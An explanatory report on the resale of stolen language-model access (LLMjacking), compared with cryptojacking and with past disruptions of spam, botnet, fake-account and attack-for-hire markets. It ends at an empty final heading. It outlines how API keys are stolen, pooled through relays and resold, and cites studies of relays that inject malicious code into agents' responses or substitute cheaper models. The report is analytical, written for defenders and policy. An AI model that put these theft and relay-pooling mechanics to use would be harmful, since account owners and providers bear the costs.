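# The market in stolen AI model access, and what it shows about incentives for misuse

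## How access to language models is stolen and resold

In the market for stolen AI model access, sellers offer unauthorised use of paid language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for less than the official price. They steal the access from account holders or get it from the provider by fraud. The company whose password or key leaked, or the provider itself, usually pays for the use. Security researchers call this unauthorised use LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model), and the cloud security company Sysdig explains that the name follows older words such as cryptojacking. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes incident responders at Google's Mandiant business who saw fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a single day, and reach $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

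### Tokens, keys and the bill

Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Providers do this on their own hardware and mostly charge software customers by the token, a fragment of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters of English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Tokens sent to the model and tokens it generates can have different prices. Some models also generate reasoning tokens that customers pay for but never see, so a short answer can cost much more than its length suggests.

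A program that sends requests to a model identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to charge. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which software reaches a model.) A person on a website logs in with a password instead, and the browser then stores a session token, another secret that it sends with each later request. Session tokens are unrelated to text tokens.

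*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider's server handles a request. It checks the credential, looks up the associated account, checks that account's permissions and limits, runs the model, and records the usage against the account. None of these steps establishes who sent the request, so a copied key works as well as the original, much like a copied credit card number, a comparison made in Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*. Key owners can reduce this risk, for instance by telling the provider to accept requests only from listed network addresses, but they have to set that up themselves.

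Many customers pay after use and may learn late that someone else has used their account. In a forum post titled *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a member of a Brazilian family with a small tyre shop, facing a bill of about $14,000, wrote that the billing data took ten hours to appear and that the automatic warning came two hours after the attack. Even an earlier warning would not have stopped the charges. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* distinguishes spending alerts, which leave the traffic running, from hard spending caps, at which the provider stops serving requests, though the total may still run slightly over. Paying in advance gives only partial protection, because customers of Anthropic, for example, can set their accounts to charge the card again whenever the credit runs low.

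The owner's account is charged for use of the stolen key until the account hits a limit or someone disables the key. The revocation time, measured from the first abuse to that cut-off, can be long. Thieves spent three weeks using a key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and consumed $600,000 of model credits (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

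### One request, from the buyer to the model and back

Sellers usually give buyers access to a relay, a service that forwards their requests to a model through accounts it controls, so a buyer need never see the stolen key. Many lawful companies also run relays. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how relays work in general, and one built on stolen accounts can work the same way.

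When a buyer wants a piece of code repaired, for example, the buyer's software sends the code to the relay with a key that the relay issued. The relay checks this key and chooses an account from its account pool, the set of accounts or provider keys it spreads customers' requests across. It attaches the chosen account's key and forwards the request. The provider sees a valid key, runs the model and charges the account. The relay then returns the answer to the buyer and counts the tokens to work out what to charge.

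The user's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the provider are encrypted separately. The relay has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, so it holds the whole exchange in readable form, including any passwords in the code. The provider also processes the text. The exchange doesn't pass through the owner of the stolen key, who finds out about it from usage records or the bill.

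Buyers risk having an intermediary tamper with the responses they receive. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones, and found that one paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into what they returned. Seventeen touched decoy cloud credentials that the researchers had planted. The relays came from online shops and public communities and were not identified as using stolen accounts, so the counts are better evidence of what an intermediary can do than of how sellers of stolen access behave.

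The buyer pays the relay, and the provider bills the account owner. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one of Google's cases, in which a relay sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a single company incurred almost $1 million in model costs.

The resale ratio puts such offers on one scale. It is the reseller's price divided by the list price, the provider's official price for the same usage:

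resale ratio = reseller's price ÷ list price

At a 90% discount, the ratio of resale price to list price is 0.1. If the provider bills the victim at list price, the victim owes $10 for every dollar the seller takes in. A flat fee has no fixed ratio, because the ratio depends on how much the buyer uses. A $60 fee gives a ratio of 0.1 if the buyer uses $600 worth of inference, and 0.01 if the buyer uses $6,000 worth.

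### The five steps of the trade

1. **Obtain.** Thieves collect API keys, cloud logins and active session tokens, some of them from public code repositories where developers left them by mistake. The victim need not be an AI customer: in several of the incidents that Sugue describes, intruders switched on model services that the organisation had never activated.
2. **Check.** Someone finds out whether each credential still works and which models it can reach.
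3. **Pool.** A relay operator combines the working credentials, so that customers notice little when one of them fails.
4. **Sell.** A storefront or private seller sets a price and issues buyers with the relay's own keys.
5. **Use.** Buyers send their requests, and the charges land upstream.

One person can do all of this, but there are signs of specialisation. According to Muncaster, Google's investigators see a "division of labor" between those who break in and those who run what the investigators call "LLM Mixers", relays that pool and resell the access. Techzine reports that Pillar Security set out decoy AI servers in December 2025 and January 2026, recorded 35,000 attack sessions, and also found a division, tracing the activity to three linked actors in a chain of finding, checking and selling access. Both companies sell security services, and attacks on decoys measure attempts rather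 than sales. If the division is real, thieves who have no customers can sell to resellers who lack the skills to break in.

### Four sources of supply

The cheap access sold in this market comes from at least four sources, and different people bear the loss in each case. Reports on the market often group these sources together.

When credentials are stolen, the provider first bills their owner. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reddit post by the owner of a small firm whose account ran up $82,314 in 48 hours on what the owner believed was a stolen Gemini key. According to the post, a Google representative cited Google's shared-responsibility terms and indicated that the charges would probably stand. If a provider forgives such a bill, it bears the loss itself. Woollacott (2026) notes in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that METR, another victim, was not paying for its tokens.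 The $600,000 is therefore the value of the usage, not money that METR lost.

Sellers also open accounts by fraud. They register repeatedly for an offer meant for one person, or sign up with a payment method that will fail, and collect the free usage. Often this is promotional credit, which providers grant to new customers or startups. Hou and colleagues mention a service named Poison Claude that advertised cheap inference drawn from such credits. Because these accounts have no legitimate owner, the provider bears the whole loss, and no customer is watching the bill.

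A third kind of seller pays for a genuine account and lets others use it against the provider's terms, so nobody receives an unexpected bill. Of the 62 AI services whose terms Hou and colleagues read, 50 restricted redistribution and 48 restricted account sharing. If the reseller pays by the token, the provider still gets paid and only loses track of who the customer is. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer describes a version of this in which middlemen accept cryptocurrency without checking identity, then fund an ordinary account for the buyer. If the reseller instead splits a flat-rate subscription among many people, the provider collects one fee but covers everyone's computing costs.

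Strangers can also use servers that people run for themselves. Anyone with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, and some owners leave the server reachable from the internet without a password. A stranger needs no key to use such a server, and doing so uses the owner's electricity and computing time. Fishbein and a colleague scanned about 4,500 machines running eleven kinds of AI software and found open instances of every kind. Some were gateways that held working keys for commercial models. A stranger's requests through such a gateway go on the owner's API bill, as they would with a stolen key.

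Buyers often cannot tell these sources apart, and neither can researchers who study relays from outside. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that do not document where their access comes from. Figures for relays or shadow APIs therefore do not measure theft.

### A commodity that does not keep

Access to language models is unusually well suited to resale. It is already measured in tokens, and the list price gives buyers and sellers a benchmark. Sellers can deliver access in seconds, with no goods to ship or fence. Buyers have no reason to prefer one working account over another, because each reaches the same model.

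Access that is uniform at the provider may not be uniform through a relay. A relay can sell access to one model but answer with another, usually cheaper, one, a practice called model substitution. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 20 relays with those from the official services. They flagged differences at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. These results are grounds for suspicion but do not establish a rate of fraud, because the sample was small and not random, and altered instructions or settings can also change answers.

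Resold access is also hard to trace to individual users. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source relay programs and found that none tied each customer to a separate provider credential by default. Many buyers therefore look like one account to the provider. If the provider closes that account, the buyers continue through the next one in the pool.

Nobody can stockpile inference, because it exists only while the model is running. A hoarder would have to store credentials instead, and those stop working. Fishbein searched files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious software for scanning, and extracted 647 distinct AI keys, about 99.5% of which no longer worked. Many of the files were old, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast a fresh key expires, but it does show that nearly all the keys in an old collection can be useless. Some keys stop working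 much sooner, because Anthropic automatically deactivates Claude keys that GitHub's scanners find in public code. Resellers disappear as well, and four of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote.

A thief therefore has a reason to use or sell a key quickly, and in one of Google's cases intruders made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. A rough formula shows what is at stake. Let *r* be the resale ratio, *u* the list value of the usage that a credential supplies each day, *T* the revocation time in days, and *C* the amount left under any hard spending cap. If the seller resells everything, the takings from that credential are

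takings = *r* × min(*uT*, *C*)

less the cost of obtaining and running it. METR's key supplied about $29,000 of usage a day on average. Had the thieves resold all of it at a ratio of 0.1, three weeks would have brought them $60,000, and a single day less than $3,000. Whether they resold any of it is another matter; the point is how much depends on *T* and *C*, which owners and providers can change.

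Shrinking this market requires understanding why people steal and buy access, and what would deter them. Low prices attract buyers, but Zhang and colleagues also point to payment barriers and regional restrictions, and Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described sales to people whom providers had banned and to entities in sanctioned countries. Buyers who only want a bargain should lose interest as the resale ratio nears 1, but those with no lawful access might pay more than list price. Deterrence depends on what makes theft, resale and abuse harder or more expensive, and on whether the people involved then stop or just move to another provider, which criminologists call displacement.

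## Cryptojacking: the earlier market in stolen computing power

Thieves made money from other people's computing long before anyone sold stolen access to language models. Cryptojackers use someone else's computer, web browser or cloud account to mine cryptocurrency, and the owner pays for the electricity or the rented machines. Researchers have studied cryptojacking since at least 2014. In some cases they could read the thieves' income from payment records, which makes the incentives easier to examine than those in the market for stolen model access.

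### How stolen computing turns into money

Mining is the work that keeps a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin running. Computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of calculation, and the first to solve it adds the next block of transactions to a shared ledger and receives new coins. A single ordinary computer would almost never win, so most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and divide each reward in proportion to their contributions.

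A thief installs mining software on a hijacked computer, has the mining pool credit the coins to the thief's wallet, and can then swap them for ordinary money at an exchange. *Botcoin* (2014), the first large-scale study of mining by botnets (networks of infected computers under one operator's control), called this a "particularly direct method" of profiting from infected PCs. Spam only pays if somebody buys the advertised product, and click fraud only pays if an advertiser is fooled. Mining requires neither, and it skips the sale, one of the five steps in the trade in model access.

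The thief's daily income is roughly

income = *p* × *R* × *h* ÷ *H*

where *p* is the price of the coin, *R* the number of new coins issued each day, *h* the stolen computing power and *H* all the computing power mining that coin. The thief controls only *h*. When other miners join, *H* rises, the puzzles get harder (miners speak of rising difficulty), and the same stolen machine earns less.

Free electricity became little help to thieves mining Bitcoin on infected desktops. Manufacturers built chips that only mine, *H* grew enormously, and each desktop's share of the rewards shrank to almost nothing. A blogger who signs as iang (2012) had predicted roughly the reverse. Because botnets pay nothing for power, iang reasoned, "stolen electricity will drive out honest mining" and the Bitcoin economy would collapse.

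Many thieves moved to Monero, a currency released in 2014. Its puzzle needs memory as well as processing power, which made ordinary computers worth using again, and its developers changed the puzzle from time to time to discourage specialised chips. Monero also conceals who paid whom, which appeals to criminals.

### What the miners earned

*Botcoin*, a study by Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, examined more than 2,000 pieces of Bitcoin-mining malware and traced the payments through Bitcoin's public ledger. Ten of the operations took in at least 4,500 bitcoin over two years, according to Patringenaru (2014), in *Using Stolen Computer Processing Cycles to Mine Bitcoin*. That was worth around $3.2 million in 2014. Another UC San Diego release on the study reported that the infected PCs were in more than 60 countries and that most operators moved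 their coins to exchanges.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, did something similar for Monero on a much larger scale. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which some 1.2 million mined or supported mining, and extracted the wallet addresses they could find. Because they couldn't follow payments through Monero's ledger, they queried mining pools, many of which publish what they have paid to each wallet. They then grouped samples into campaigns based on shared wallets, servers or other infrastructure.

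The 2,235 campaigns with recorded payments had mined about 741,000 Monero, or 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil valued the coins at about $58 million. The coin count is probably too low, because at least one pool popular with criminals published no payment data. The dollar figure is less certain, because nobody knows when the thieves sold their coins. The researchers used the exchange rate on the day of each payment where they had a date, and an average of $54 per coin where they didn't.

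The top ten campaigns mined about 60% of the coins, and one of them mined 22%, worth some $20 million. Most campaigns were small, with 2,013 of them (90%) mining fewer than 100 coins each. The method can count separate criminals who rented the same infrastructure as one campaign, so the true concentration may be somewhat lower. Still, mining malware sold on underground forums for about $35 on average, and one would expect many small earners when entry is so cheap.

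The same data show how much the value of a campaign's coins depended on the coin's price. Two of the top ten campaigns mined 22,520 and 21,389 coins. The first amount was worth about $5 million and the second about $42,000, because the pools had paid them at different times.

Browser mining earned less per site. Coinhive, a service launched in September 2017, supplied a script that mined Monero on a visitor's computer while a web page stayed open. It kept 30% of the proceeds. Coinhive offered the script as an alternative to advertising, but many sites ran it without asking visitors, and intruders planted it on sites they had broken into. Konoth and colleagues estimated that 1,735 such sites earned a combined $188,878 a month, or about $109 each. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite this figure but consider such estimates unreliable, because they depend on guesses about how many people visit, how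 long they stay and what devices they use.

### Fifty-three dollars lost for each dollar earned

Cloud accounts gave thieves access to far more computing power than a home PC, and left the victim with an itemised bill. The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Sysdig's *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), which traced ten wallets to TeamTNT, a group (possibly one person) that broke into cloud servers. The wallets had received about 40 Monero, worth roughly $8,100 at prices from around April 2022. Sysdig then tested mining on various types of machine rented from Amazon, and found a median cost of about $11,000 per coin. At that rate, TeamTNT's coins would have cost its victims about $430,000, which gives the widely quoted figure of $53 lost for every $1 earned.

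The ratio is the cost of renting enough computing to mine one coin, divided by the coin's price, which was then a little over $200. Including any wallets that Lang missed would raise both totals without changing the ratio, but the ratio does depend on the coin's price. If Monero had been worth twice as much, victims would have lost about $27 per dollar earned. The estimate also assumes that victims paid Amazon's prices for all of the computing, and it doesn't use any victim's actual bill. A company that owned its servers might have lost only some electricity and speed.

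Trend Micro's *Cloud Systems Are the New Battleground for Crypto Mining Threat Actors* (2022) instead reports the increase in operating costs, which was up to 600% for each infected system. Because this is a maximum, it is little guide to the typical victim's costs. Both companies sell cloud security and have an interest in reporting large numbers, although Lang's derivation is open enough for anyone to check.

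The incentive is clear even if the ratio is off by a factor of several. Nobody who paid Amazon's prices would have mined Monero this way, because they would have spent $11,000 to earn about $200. A thief instead weighs the $200 against the costs of finding vulnerable machines, keeping the software running, and perhaps getting caught. If these come to less than $200 per coin, mining is equally profitable for the thief whether the victim loses $1,100 or $110,000.

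Thieves care about a victim's loss only when it leads to discovery. Owners notice slow machines and large bills, so some mining malware runs only when a computer is idle. This protects the thief's income and also happens to disrupt the owner less.

### What reduced mining, and what only moved it

Blocking Coinhive seems mostly to have led its users to switch services or work around the blocks. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) reported that when companies began to block Coinhive, its users appeared to turn to lesser-known alternatives. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) found 836 sites that loaded the script directly from Coinhive, and 940 that contacted Coinhive's mining servers without fetching the script from Coinhive, probably to get around blocklists.

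Wallet bans had a similar weakness. In September 2018 Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported wallets belonging to the most profitable campaign in their data to the largest pools. In October one pool banned two of the wallets, one with connections from more than 5,000 internet addresses and the other from more than 8,000, and the operator moved to another pool. The campaign's income fell considerably, but Monero also changed its puzzle in October, so the drop can't be attributed to the ban alone. Operators of a second campaign also switched pools after a ban, and kept earning after the puzzle changed. Some pools refused to ban wallets at all.

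Changes to Monero's puzzle look more effective, although their purpose was to keep out specialised chips. Each change required miners to update their software. Honest miners could do this easily, but a thief had to update thousands of infected machines or pay a botnet operator for fresh installations. By Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's count, 72% of campaigns had stopped by the April 2018 change, 89% by the October 2018 change and 96% by the March 2019 change.

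These percentages are cumulative shares of all the campaigns in the data, including many that had ended earlier for other reasons. It is fairer to count only the campaigns still active after the April change, about three in five of which had stopped by the time of the October one. The data also end in April 2019, so some operators may have just been slow to update after the last change. Large campaigns were more likely to survive. A third of those that had mined more than 10,000 coins were still active after October 2018, compared with 9% of those that had mined fewer than 100.

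Stopping the thief's income did not necessarily help the victim, because an outdated miner earns nothing but keeps using the infected computer's processor until someone removes it.

Coinhive closed on March 8, 2019. Its operators said the business "isn't economically viable anymore", and blamed a change to Monero's protocol and a fall of up to 85% in the coin's price over the previous year. In *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020) rechecked 2,770 sites that an earlier study had found mining, and only 24 still were. Those 24 used eight scripts, and a search for these scripts across the web found 632 sites.

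The drop from 2,770 to 24 overstates the decline, because rechecking old sites misses miners that have set up elsewhere. Some of the old sites would have stopped mining anyway, and of 500 that the researchers inspected by hand, 92 had gone offline. The count of 632 shows that browser mining survived the closure, but there is no matching figure from before it, so how much of the mining moved is unknown.

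The hand inspection is better evidence. Of those 500 sites, 58 were still trying to reach Coinhive's dead servers, while only six ran another mining script, although replacements were available. Low returns are a likely reason. Varlioglu and colleagues cite research that found that, even before Coinhive closed, mining was more profitable than advertising only when a visitor stayed on a site for more than five and a half minutes.

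Prices fell, the protocol changed and the main service closed, all within about a year, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline. All three reduced the income from every stolen machine. Blocklists and wallet bans did not reduce it for thieves who found a way around them, and those earning the most had the strongest incentive to do so.

### Cryptojacking in 2025 and 2026

Cryptojacking increased again after the lull. The security company SonicWall (2023) reported a 399% rise in volume in the first half of 2023, four years after Coinhive closed. Mining attacks are still common. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reported that mining software attacked 213,003 users of the company's products between April and June 2026, about three times the 71,860 who faced ransomware. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025* gave a higher figure for miners,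 more than 254,000.

These counts cover only Kaspersky's customers, and they measure detections rather than money earned. Miners are also widespread in data from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit with less commercial interest in reporting threats. Its *Top 10 Malware Q4 2025* (2026), which draws on monitoring services for US state and local bodies, ranks a mining program called CoinMiner second by number of detections.

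Thieves still move quickly when new machines become vulnerable. Google Cloud found that several groups were installing miners within 48 hours after a software flaw was disclosed in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a recent campaign that hid its use of graphics processors, which also run many AI models.

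### Why stolen model access is a different business

A mining pool pays the going rate for whatever computing power a thief sends it. But inference is worth money only to someone who wants the model's answers, so thieves who have no use for them must find customers, collect payment and keep a relay working. This takes effort and leaves a storefront for investigators to find.

In exchange, the thief can keep more of the stolen value. By Lang's figures, TeamTNT turned each dollar of cloud computing into about two cents. A seller of model access at a resale ratio of 0.1 collects ten cents for each dollar of usage at list price, before expenses. An intruder who could either mine cryptocurrency or resell model access therefore has a reason to try resale first, if there are buyers.

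The two businesses also differ in who sets the price. Traders set Monero's price on exchanges, so no company can lower it to make theft less attractive. A model provider sets its own list price, and resellers who rely on customers looking for a discount have to charge less. If the provider halves its price, those resellers must lower theirs or lose much of their appeal.

AI providers also have more direct control over stolen access than Monero's developers and mining pools had over stolen computing power. The developers could change the mining puzzle only for all miners at once, and a miner banned from one pool could move the same infected machines to another. A stolen API key works only with the provider that issued it. When the provider disables the key, this ends both the thief's income from it and the charges to its owner, and the thief needs another key to continue.

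## Botnets, attacks for hire and fake accounts: what disrupted earlier crime markets

Disabling a stolen key hurts a seller only if the seller can't easily get another. Researchers, often posing as customers, studied how fast and at what price criminals replace what they lose in the markets for spam, infected computers and fake accounts, which developed before and alongside cryptojacking. The effects of some interventions lasted two weeks and those of others lasted months, and much of the difference seems to depend on which part of the business the criminals lost.

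### How cybercrime split into trades

Early spammers sent the email, built the shop, stocked the goods, took the payments and dealt with complaints themselves. By 2015 the same scam might involve a dozen parties, according to *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a survey of research on the underground economy by Thomas, Huang and colleagues. It gives the example of a spammer advertising fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys Twitter accounts in bulk from a merchant, who rents internet addresses to hide behind and pays workers to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups. A separate company, the affiliate programme, runs the shop, takes the card payment and has a manufacturer ship the bag. The spammer gets a commission, typically 30–50% in this line of business.

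The survey distinguishes profit centres, which take money from outsiders, from support centres, which sell services to other criminals. Support centres depend on profit centres because the money must ultimately come from outside the underground.

Specialisation lets people with little skill commit crimes that once needed a great deal of it. It also makes each criminal dependent on suppliers. The survey lists what some of those suppliers asked:

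| Goods or service | Asking price per thousand |
|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHAs | $1–2 |
| Hotmail accounts | $4–30 |
| Mobile SIM cards | $140–420 |
| Google accounts verified by phone | $80–500 |
| Infected computers, US and UK | $100–180 |
| Infected computers, other European countries | $20–160 |
| Infected computers, elsewhere | under $10 |

These prices show what was for sale. Thomas, Huang and colleagues left open how many criminals bought these services and how many still did the work themselves.

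A defender can use this dependence by looking for the scarce step, the part of the business for which criminals have few alternatives and which takes time or money to replace. The harm from losing a resource has two parts:

harm to the criminal = cost of replacing it + income lost in the meantime

Then the defender makes that step more expensive and watches the black market. If the price of the goods rises and stays up, the step probably depends on something scarce. If sellers have working stock again within days at the old price, either the step was easy to replace or the defender stopped interfering with it. Regular test purchases can measure both the price and the availability of working stock.

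### Infected computers by the thousand

Pay-per-install services sell access to infected computers. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) describes how they work. A client supplies malware and pays for a number of installations, and can choose the countries. Affiliates, who are independent contractors, infect computers with a small program called a downloader. The downloader fetches and runs the client's malware, then reports the affiliate's identification number so that the service can pay the affiliate.

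The researchers wrote programs that imitated the downloaders of four services and collected what the services sent. Between August 2010 and February 2011 they made over a million downloads, which contained 9,153 distinct programs. Twelve of the twenty most widespread malware families at the time used these services.

At the advertised prices, 10,000 infected computers cost $1,000–1,800 in the US or Britain and less than $100 in much of the world, because computers in some countries were worth more to clients. Fake antivirus software, which frightens people into paying for a useless product, was installed mainly in Europe and the US, where a client could expect victims to read the message and own a credit card. Rustock, a program that sends spam, was installed everywhere, since a spammer needs little more than an internet address.

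This made infected computers a poor target for anyone trying to shut down a botnet. After defenders took down the MegaD botnet, it fully recovered within a month. In 2008 other network operators cut off McColo, a hosting company whose machines controlled some of the largest botnets, and spam worldwide dropped by more than 35%. The spammers took five months to move elsewhere. One plausible reason for the slower recovery is that they had to replace the control machines, which they couldn't buy by the thousand.

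Caballero and colleagues were wary of treating pay-per-install as the scarce step, even though there were far fewer services than malware families. They thought operators could easily set the services up again, and recommended identifying and arresting the people behind them. Clients weren't loyal to one supplier either, and seven of the twenty malware families that the researchers downloaded most came through more than one service. The business model also spread to less plainly criminal software. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) examined four large commercial networks, whose customers paid $0.10–1.50 for each installation of programs such as ad injectors, and estimated that such networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week.

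### Three banks behind most of the spam

People who bought pills, replica watches and pirated software through spam usually paid by card. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) set out to trace everything such a sale required. From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and grouped them by the affiliate programme that ran them. They then placed more than 100 orders to see who shipped the goods and which banks received the payments.

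The researchers learned which banks handled payment for 76 of the orders, and there were only 13. Three of these banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar from any of about 900 registrars. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly take the business. Even the middlemen who rent out such accounts needed at least five days, and they held back part of the takings in case of trouble. Scarcity therefore depends at least as much on how hard a supplier is to replace as on how concentrated the suppliers are.

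Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months without intervening. Many programmes stayed with the same bank, and most of those that moved went to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. This fits the idea that spammers had few alternatives, although nobody was yet forcing them to look hard for more.

In 2011 and 2012, brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the merchants to the card networks. Thomas, Huang and colleagues, summarising measurements by Damon McCoy and others, report that payment processing failed for months at a time and that a bank that dropped a merchant could keep more than $1 million of its money. One affiliate complained on a forum of "a mass of declines, cancels and pendings". The defender had the economic advantage, because one successful purchase was enough to identify an account that had taken the seller weeks to obtain.

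Sellers responded by screening out customers who looked like investigators. They also stopped selling the products of companies that complained, which satisfied those companies but left the sellers free to keep selling other companies' products.

McCoy co-wrote both the 2015 survey and *Click Trajectories*, so the survey's favourable view of payment interventions isn't independent. The forum complaints are useful because the people who made them had no reason to make the method look good.

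### Disabling millions of Twitter accounts

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought fake Twitter accounts, with Twitter's permission, from 27 merchants about every two weeks for ten months. The merchants filled 140 of 144 orders, delivering about 120,000 accounts at a median price of four cents each. Most orders arrived within a day.

The researchers looked for patterns in how each merchant's software created accounts, such as how it made up names and how fast it filled in the form. They used these patterns to search every account registered over the previous year and found several million fakes, which Twitter shut down in the spring of 2013. Judging by the purchased accounts, the search caught about 95% of the accounts the merchants had made, including unsold ones. Catching the unsold accounts mattered because merchants kept accounts for a median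 of 31 days before selling them, and buyers valued older accounts.

Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered again from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. They received 14,067 accounts, 90% of which did not work on arrival. One seller wrote that "all of the stock got suspended" and that the same had happened to everyone. Two weeks later, sellers had working accounts again, though 54% of a further 6,879 accounts did not work on arrival.

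The price barely moved, which might suggest that the whole operation had failed. But buyers need accounts that work:

cost per working account = price ÷ share of accounts that work

When accounts were advertised at four cents and only 10% of them worked, a usable account cost 40 cents, ten times the advertised price. When 46% worked, it cost about nine cents. Some merchants offered free replacements for 48 hours, and buyers who got them would have paid less. Even so, anyone who tracked only the advertised price would have missed most of the effect.

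The effect faded because Twitter had removed the merchants' stock of accounts without yet making new ones harder to create. The same study has some evidence that email confirmation and CAPTCHAs make this harder. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, against $30 for those without one. When Twitter demanded CAPTCHAs, they stopped 92% of the merchants' attempts, but the merchants' software kept retrying.

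### The price of a phone number

Google required some new users to enter a code sent by text message, so a seller who wanted thousands of accounts needed thousands of phone numbers. The 2015 survey reports that this raised the black-market price of Google accounts from about $30 per thousand to as much as $500. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, the slides for a 2014 study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, puts phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times the price of others. By comparison, the slides list human CAPTCHA solving at $0.70 per thousand.

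For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts over ten months and obtained a random sample of 300,000 more from Google. Many sellers avoided the expense of SIM cards by using free internet telephone services, which accounted for 24% of the verifications. The rest used mobile numbers from countries where SIM cards were cheap, including India and Indonesia.

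Google then blocked the free services that sellers abused most and limited verifications through certain mobile carriers. Account prices rose by 30–40%, according to the 2015 survey. Some of that increase reversed an earlier drop of about the same size, which the 2014 study links to sellers' use of cheap phone numbers. The market survived, and by 2015 sellers had become better at obtaining foreign SIM cards.

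Still, Google raised the cost of making every future account, whereas Twitter destroyed accounts that sellers had already made. Whether a higher cost stops anyone depends on what the account is worth. At $500 per thousand, an account costs 50 cents, which may be too much for a spammer who expects to lose it within hours. But if the account came with $5 of free model use, which a seller could resell at a resale ratio of 0.1, it would bring in 50 cents and the seller would break even. With $50 of free use, it would bring in $5, and the phone check would hardly matter.

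### Police action against attacks for hire

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's site or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers need no technical skill. According to the 2015 survey, prices started as low as $10 a month, and leaked records from one booter showed more than 300 customers and 48,000 attacks.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack measurements with a statistical model's estimates of how many attacks would have occurred without each police action or other disruption. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. When HackForums, a site where booters found many of their customers, closed its section for them, attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018 combined arrests with the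 seizure of many booter sites at once, and attacks were down by a third for at least ten weeks.

Customers' ability to switch easily between booters could explain this pattern. If one site closes, they can move to another, but finding another is harder if many sites close together or if the place where people hear about them closes. However, the comparison is over time and has no proper control group, and other things may have changed in the same weeks.

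Later takedowns look less encouraging. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) followed a wave of international seizures that began in December 2022. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. The returning sites had lost most of their visitors, which suggests a known name and address were harder to replace than the servers. Worldwide attack volume still recovered within about six weeks.

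### Where the offenders went

Shutting down one criminal business can look like a success even when another replaces it. Fake antivirus programmes took in an estimated $130 million from 2008 to 2010, then stopped abruptly in 2011 after banks, police and researchers froze their payments and dismantled a botnet that distributed the software. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, became the leading successor in 2012 and 2013. It avoided the card networks by taking payment in Bitcoin and prepaid vouchers. The affiliates who had spread fake antivirus software had an obvious use for a new product, but the 2015 survey doesn't establish that the same people moved to ransomware.

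Arrests also left openings for competitors. In 2013, Russian police arrested the alleged author of Blackhole, then the most popular exploit kit (a package of tools for infecting visitors to a web page). Several new kits took its place.

Some defenders acted too slowly even to displace crime. Luxury brands went to court to seize tens of thousands of domain names from sellers of counterfeits. A seizure typically took two months. By then the seller had done plenty of business and had spare domains ready, so sales continued largely unaffected.

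Thomas, Huang and colleagues conclude from this history that no strategy will completely deter offenders. That seems right, but offenders who have to move to a new bank or payment system usually lose time, and sometimes all the money in the old one. When the US government closed Liberty Reserve, a digital currency through which criminals had allegedly laundered $6 billion, users could go elsewhere but lost whatever they had in their accounts. By 2015 no single service had replaced it on the same scale.

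### Why advertised prices mislead

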